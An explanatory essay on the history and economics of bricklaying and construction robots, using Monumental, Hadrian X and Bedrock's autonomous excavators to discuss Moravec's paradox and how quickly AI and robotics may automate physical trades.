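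Selling walls helped Monumental start before its robots were ready. While masons still had to build the corners, the company paid them. Al Khafaji told Mereu that contractors would never have tolerated that limitation in a machine they had bought, but were fine with it as long as the wall got built. Once the robots could build corners, Monumental could stop paying masons for that work, and the customer didn't have to change anything. With SAM, the contractor had to supply the masons for whatever the robot couldn't do.

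The arrangement is also easy for a contractor to accept. According to Bricks & Bytes, the contractor chooses the brick and mortar, pays by the square metre or by the brick, and can go back to a human crew at any time. Monumental bears the cost of breakdowns, bad weather and defects. It charges about what human masons charge. Al Khafaji had expected to have to undercut them, but found that "no one cares". Kahn says this is because most contractors pass their costs on to the developer, and some even said they would pay extra to be sure the work would finish on time.

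Contractors care more about getting a crew at all. Estimates of how many more bricklayers Britain needs range from 20,000 in Bricks & Bytes to 75,000 in Kahn, but only about 1,990 people completed a bricklaying apprenticeship there in 2024. When a builder can't find a mason, a robot is worth having even if it only matches one, and Monumental can add more teams to a site to speed it up. But a shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the Stuttgart group of the 1990s also had one in its favour and its robot never became a product.

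Cheap hardware probably helped. Kahn puts the components of Monumental's robots at $25,000, about a tenth of what competing machines cost. That figure excludes assembly and the large engineering staff, but an idle robot still costs Monumental little, while an idle Hadrian ties up millions of dollars.

Monumental seems to have a lot of idle capacity. Its 150 robots are enough for 50 teams, so nearly 50 homes in three months is about one home per team. Human bricklayers would normally finish the brickwork of a house much faster. Many of the robots were probably new, in reserve or busy on other structures, so this calculation is a poor measure of how fast a team works, but it does show that output can't be judged from fleet size.

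It is harder to tell whether the robots save labour. In 2024 Monumental's service included a human bricklayer, who oversaw the robots and did the rest of the work on the wall. If each team of three robots had its own bricklayer and laid bricks no faster than a mason, the bricklayer and robots would have produced only somewhat more than a bricklayer and a labourer do by hand. The gain becomes large only if one person can oversee several teams. Monumental may have reached that point by now, since the robots can do more of the wall, but it hasn't published its output per worker.

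Bricks & Bytes, which is enthusiastic about the company, notes that public reporting also omits its revenue, its margin on each wall, the share of time its robots are working and their speed against a human crew. Without the margin, the price is weak evidence of the cost. A company with $60 million from investors can charge the same as a bricklayer and lose money on every wall without its customers knowing.

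## What bricklaying can tell us about AI and physical work

Potter's essay doesn't discuss AI forecasts or mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can be good at reasoning tasks people find hard but bad at the perception and movement people find easy. Others have made the connection, though few seem to cite the essay by name.

William Benzon, who writes the New Savanna blog, concluded from Potter's essay that the physical world is tricky in ways that are hard to foresee until someone tries to deal with it, and that this is one reason it is so difficult to estimate the chances of success in robotics and AI. He predicted that some efforts would succeed unexpectedly and others would fail where success had looked certain, but he didn't predict that robots would be slow to arrive.

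Potter returned to the subject in *Robot Dexterity Still Seems Hard* (2025). In an online discussion under that title, a reader who had worked with industrial robots since the 1990s said that positioning a robot is easy, and that the big problem is getting it to feel what it is doing.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Bricklaying seems to fit this paradox, since SAM could work out from a digital map where thousands of bricks belonged, but masons still had to tap some of them level.

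Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had up to a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, and people now do both so well that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec argued that it seems difficult only because people haven't had time to master it.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) argues that a skill's age can't fully explain why it is hard to automate. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil expects a skill to be hard to automate if it is old and was also very valuable for survival and reproduction, because evolution had both time and pressure to improve it.

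Evolution can't have encoded such skills directly in the genes. Erdil estimates that the connections in a human brain hold about 100 terabytes of information, and the genome about 400 megabytes. The genes can therefore specify only the brain's general structure, some instincts and a way of learning. Erdil infers that people have better learning methods than AI for some tasks, and that AI needs far more data to make up for this.

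Erdil also thinks the paradox is surprising because people judge how hard a task is by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Handling objects looks easy because almost everyone does it well, while mathematics looks hard because a few people are vastly better at it than the rest. If this is right, AI should first automate the tasks where the best people are furthest ahead of the average person with the same training. Erdil expected software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated early, and car repair, plumbing and surgery to take longer. Bricklaying isn't on either list, but it presumably belongs with plumbing.

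The main criticism of the paradox is that nobody has tested it, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A proper test would take a sample of tasks and rate how hard each one is for people and for AI. But researchers mostly talk about tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing football or searching the web. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites, even if they aren't.

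This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against Erdil's version, which gives a reason why particular skills should be hard and doesn't depend on the overall correlation. Narayanan's other example, computer vision, is a bigger problem for Erdil. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. Sight is among the oldest and most useful skills, so evolutionary pressure evidently doesn't prevent a skill from being automated once there is enough data and computing power. Narayanan warns that the paradox gives "false comfort" about robotics because a breakthrough there could come just as suddenly.

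### The argument for caution

The argument from bricklaying to slow automation has three steps:

1. Bricklaying is one of the easiest jobs on a building site to automate.
2. People have tried to automate it for well over a century, and nearly all of them have failed.
3. Harder jobs will therefore take even longer.

Bricklaying is repetitive, but repetition helps a machine only if the same action keeps having the same result, and on wet mortar it doesn't. Al Khafaji told Wessling that Monumental chose bricklaying partly because it is difficult, reasoning that a team that could automate it could probably take on many other jobs on site. He estimated that 10% of Monumental's technology is specific to bricklaying and the other 90% is for operating robots on a building site in general. If he is right, Monumental's progress suggests that other trades are closer to automation than they look. But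 he has an interest in thinking so, and all the work Monumental has reported so far is brickwork.

The century of failure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the attempts came before machines could learn to see. The earliest machines couldn't measure anything, and even in 1992 a robot took a long time to check one brick. We can learn little from these failures about a robot that can recognise a brick instantly. Forecasters have wrongly assumed before that the limits of existing technology would persist. Epoch AI gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that computerisation would depend on how well programmers could plan for every contingency. Systems that learn from data then made much of that planning unnecessary.

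Of the recent bricklaying robots, Monumental's rely most clearly on trained vision models, and Monumental is also the company that is growing. This is some evidence that trained vision models help, but it comes from only one company. Cheap hardware, a shortage of bricklayers and a business model that contractors liked could also explain Monumental's growth.

Some of the failures were commercial, not technical. Hadrian X built nine houses that passed independent checks, but FBR still nearly ran out of money. The distinction matters a lot for predicting what robots will be able to do, but much less for predicting when they will replace workers, because a robot that works still has to sell before it can replace anyone.

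Even if bricklaying were easy and the failures were technical, one trade would be a small sample. It is also a biased one, because people write about bricklaying precisely because it resisted machines. A fair sample would include jobs that machines have mostly taken over without much trouble, such as mixing concrete.

AI could also make robots cheaper to design. Bricklaying is a small market for a machine that takes years of engineering, and many other trades are smaller still. If AI did most of the design and programming, it might be worth building robots for trades that were previously too small to cover the cost. This is plausible, but the history of bricklaying robots can't confirm it, and some of the work would still have to happen on site. Al Khafaji says Monumental needs more examples of brick colours, weather, regions and regulations before it can expand tenfold or a hundredfold.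 Faster programming would help the company use that data, but it would still have to build walls to collect it.

Finally, builders can change the job to suit the robot. Samuel Regan, who works in manufacturing automation, made this point in a comment on Potter's essay that New Savanna reprinted. He had seen quite a few projects replace a human operator with a robot and end up slower, because the process suited human strengths. He expected successful masonry robots to use something other than standard bricklaying, perhaps larger interlocking bricks or prefabricated sections of wall. Warehouse work has likewise changed to suit robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, describes how soft packaging and suction grippers developed together, because suction is the quickest and easiest way to pick up a soft parcel.

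FBR's adhesive and large blocks are a step in this direction. Reframe Systems, an American company, goes further and aims to build entire homes in small robotic factories. If that works, it could remove much of the labour of building a wall without anyone building a good robotic bricklayer. But redesign is much easier for new buildings than for repairs, where a plumber or mason has to deal with whatever is already there.

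### Which jobs on site are going first

Digging is now ahead of bricklaying in at least one respect, because some excavators work with nobody on board. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, adds sensors and a computer to a contractor's existing excavator. According to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), the company says that it can do this within a day and that it began paid work without operators in mid-August 2026. Construction Dive reports that this followed a year of testing under human supervision. The sites include a water treatment plant in Nevada and a project that involves moving 1.2 million cubic yards (about 920,000 cubic metres) of earth.

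Excavation is difficult for a computer because every scoop changes the ground the machine has to interpret before the next one. But it has two advantages over bricklaying. First, Al Khafaji points out that earthmoving machines are heavy and "not precise", so an error that would ruin a wall may not matter in a pit. Second, builders mechanised digging long ago. The excavator already supplies the force, so Bedrock only has to replace the operator's eyes and judgement, while a bricklaying company also has to invent the machine.

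Bedrock's excavators also take over only part of the operator's job. A contractor quoted by The Robot Report said that the robot would handle the monotonous loading of trucks, leaving skilled operators for more specialised work. Evidence that the machines save labour is still thin. Dina (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that investors valued the company at $4.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.75 billion in February. The valuation reflects what investors expect the machines to earn and doesn't measure how much labour they have saved.

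Al Khafaji divides house building into preparing the ground, building the shell, and finishing the inside. He sees the most robotics activity in groundwork, little competition in shells, and even less interest in finishing. This doesn't quite match what has happened elsewhere. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, writes that for years the most successful site robots were small, adaptable machines for repetitive tasks, and that this is only now beginning to change.

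Ng (2026) reports in *Turning to robots amid S’pore’s construction labour crunch* that builders in Singapore have used more than 25 types of robot on about 60 projects, up from almost none in 2022. Painting robots are among the most common, although painting is a finishing job. Other machines spray concrete onto tunnel walls, drill, break up concrete and install wall panels. At a large outdoor stage, robots made a gentle, even slope for drainage more accurately than workers could by eye.

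Many of these robots treat surfaces or remove material rather than assemble anything. A painting robot has to cover the wall evenly, but it doesn't have to stack pieces or interlock them at corners. The panel installer does assemble a wall, but from a few large pieces, which suits a machine's strength. The stage of construction therefore seems a poor guide to what robots will do next. The precision required, the number of separate parts and whether a machine already does the heavy work are probably better guides.

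Singapore also shows how slowly useful robots can spread. The 60 projects are only about 5% of the country's larger ones, even though the government has pushed hard for robots. One public developer has required robots in its construction tenders since late 2025, and 16 of the 31 public housing projects tendered since 2025 will use them. Painting robots cost S$80,000 to S$180,000. Grants cover part of this, but contractors told Ng they hesitate to spend so much on machines that may not work.

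### The value of automating one trade

A painting subcontractor told Ng that one worker with three robots could do work that used to take six people. This is a large gain for the subcontractor, but painting is only one of the many trades a building needs, so the gain for the whole project is much smaller.

Suppose a task takes a share *s* of all the labour in a project, and a machine makes the people doing it *k* times as productive. The task used to take *s*, and now it takes *s*/*k*. The share of the project's labour saved is

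$$s - \frac{s}{k} = s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

For example, if bricklaying were 10% of the labour in a house and robots made it five times as productive, they would save 0.10 × (1 − 1/5), or 8%, of the total labour. An infinitely fast robot would save 10%, only two percentage points more.

The *k* in this formula has to be the gain in crew productivity, not in lay rate. ForConstructionPros' figures imply a *k* of roughly two or three for SAM, which would give a saving of 5 to 6.7% in the same example. This may help explain why contractors weren't eager to reorganise a whole site around one machine.

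The formula can understate the benefit when one trade delays all the others. If the roofers and electricians are waiting for a wall and no bricklayer is available, a robot that can start soon is worth more than the bricklaying hours it saves. Monumental sells its walls under similar conditions.

It also favours general-purpose robots. Ten machines that each made a different tenth of the work five times as productive would together save 80% of the labour. The work left for people then limits the gain. If robots did half the work on a house without human help, each worker could build twice as much, and if robots did nine tenths, ten times as much. A large effect on construction therefore depends on robots learning many trades, including ones that need dexterity.

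### When robots will have good hands

Brooks, who has built robots for decades, predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he isn't neutral, but his argument is about data.

Many humanoid companies hope to train robots on videos of people using their hands, much as others trained language models on text. Brooks replies that learning worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and process them while preserving what people need to understand them. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed,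 she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks thinks video alone can't teach a robot what she felt through her fingertips.

To illustrate how far robots had to go, Brooks cited 15 household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had just proposed as a "Humanoid Olympics". Within months, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more.

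The robot had no force sensors. People guided it through each task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model learned from the recordings. Cameras on the wrist, close to the fingers, let the robot infer force from how things bend and squash. For example, it spread peanut butter by watching the knife press into the bread, which Holson had thought would require a sense of touch. Spreading mortar is a fairly similar task, although mortar also has to support what is built on top of it.

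This is strong evidence against the idea that robots can't learn delicate work from cameras. But Brooks's forecast was about profit, not demonstrations, so this doesn't refute it. Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, but he still thinks reliability and safety are the main obstacles. A robot that folds one sock might fail with a different sock, table or lighting. Each step towards handling more situations seems to take about ten times as much data. Monumental's trouble with black bricks was a small example of the same problem.

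Other roboticists are divided on what is missing. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics says his company's humanoid can't reliably handle every staircase and door. Learned control has made robots much better at walking, but most models learn positions, not forces. A robot can often get round this by moving slowly. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, thinks useful humanoids will need explicit control of force. Russ Tedrake of MIT favours collecting much more data. He doesn't blame the hardware, since today's robots are very capable when a person operates them remotely. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the current type of model is "doomed to fail".

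The forecasts vary just as widely. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the problem "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Understanding AI predicts that the remaining obstacles will take many years, perhaps decades, to overcome, partly because robots also have to be cheap, safe and able to work for hours without breaking down.

Bricklaying is relevant to only part of this dispute. Monumental's robots lay bricks without fingers, so we can learn little from the trade's history about how soon a robot will be able to wire a socket. Moving slowly is also less of a problem for a company that can put several cheap robots on the same wall. The history is more useful for understanding how long it takes to turn a working machine into a business. Hadrian X shows how long that can be, and self-driving cars have taken a similar path. Holson notes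 that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

Narayanan concludes from delays like this that governments can prepare for the robots that already exist and don't have to guess which ones are coming, since even breakthroughs take years to spread. But the next delay may be shorter, because later companies can reuse what the first ones learned. Bedrock, whose founding team included former Waymo engineers, began charging for an excavator with no one in the cab about two years after the company started.
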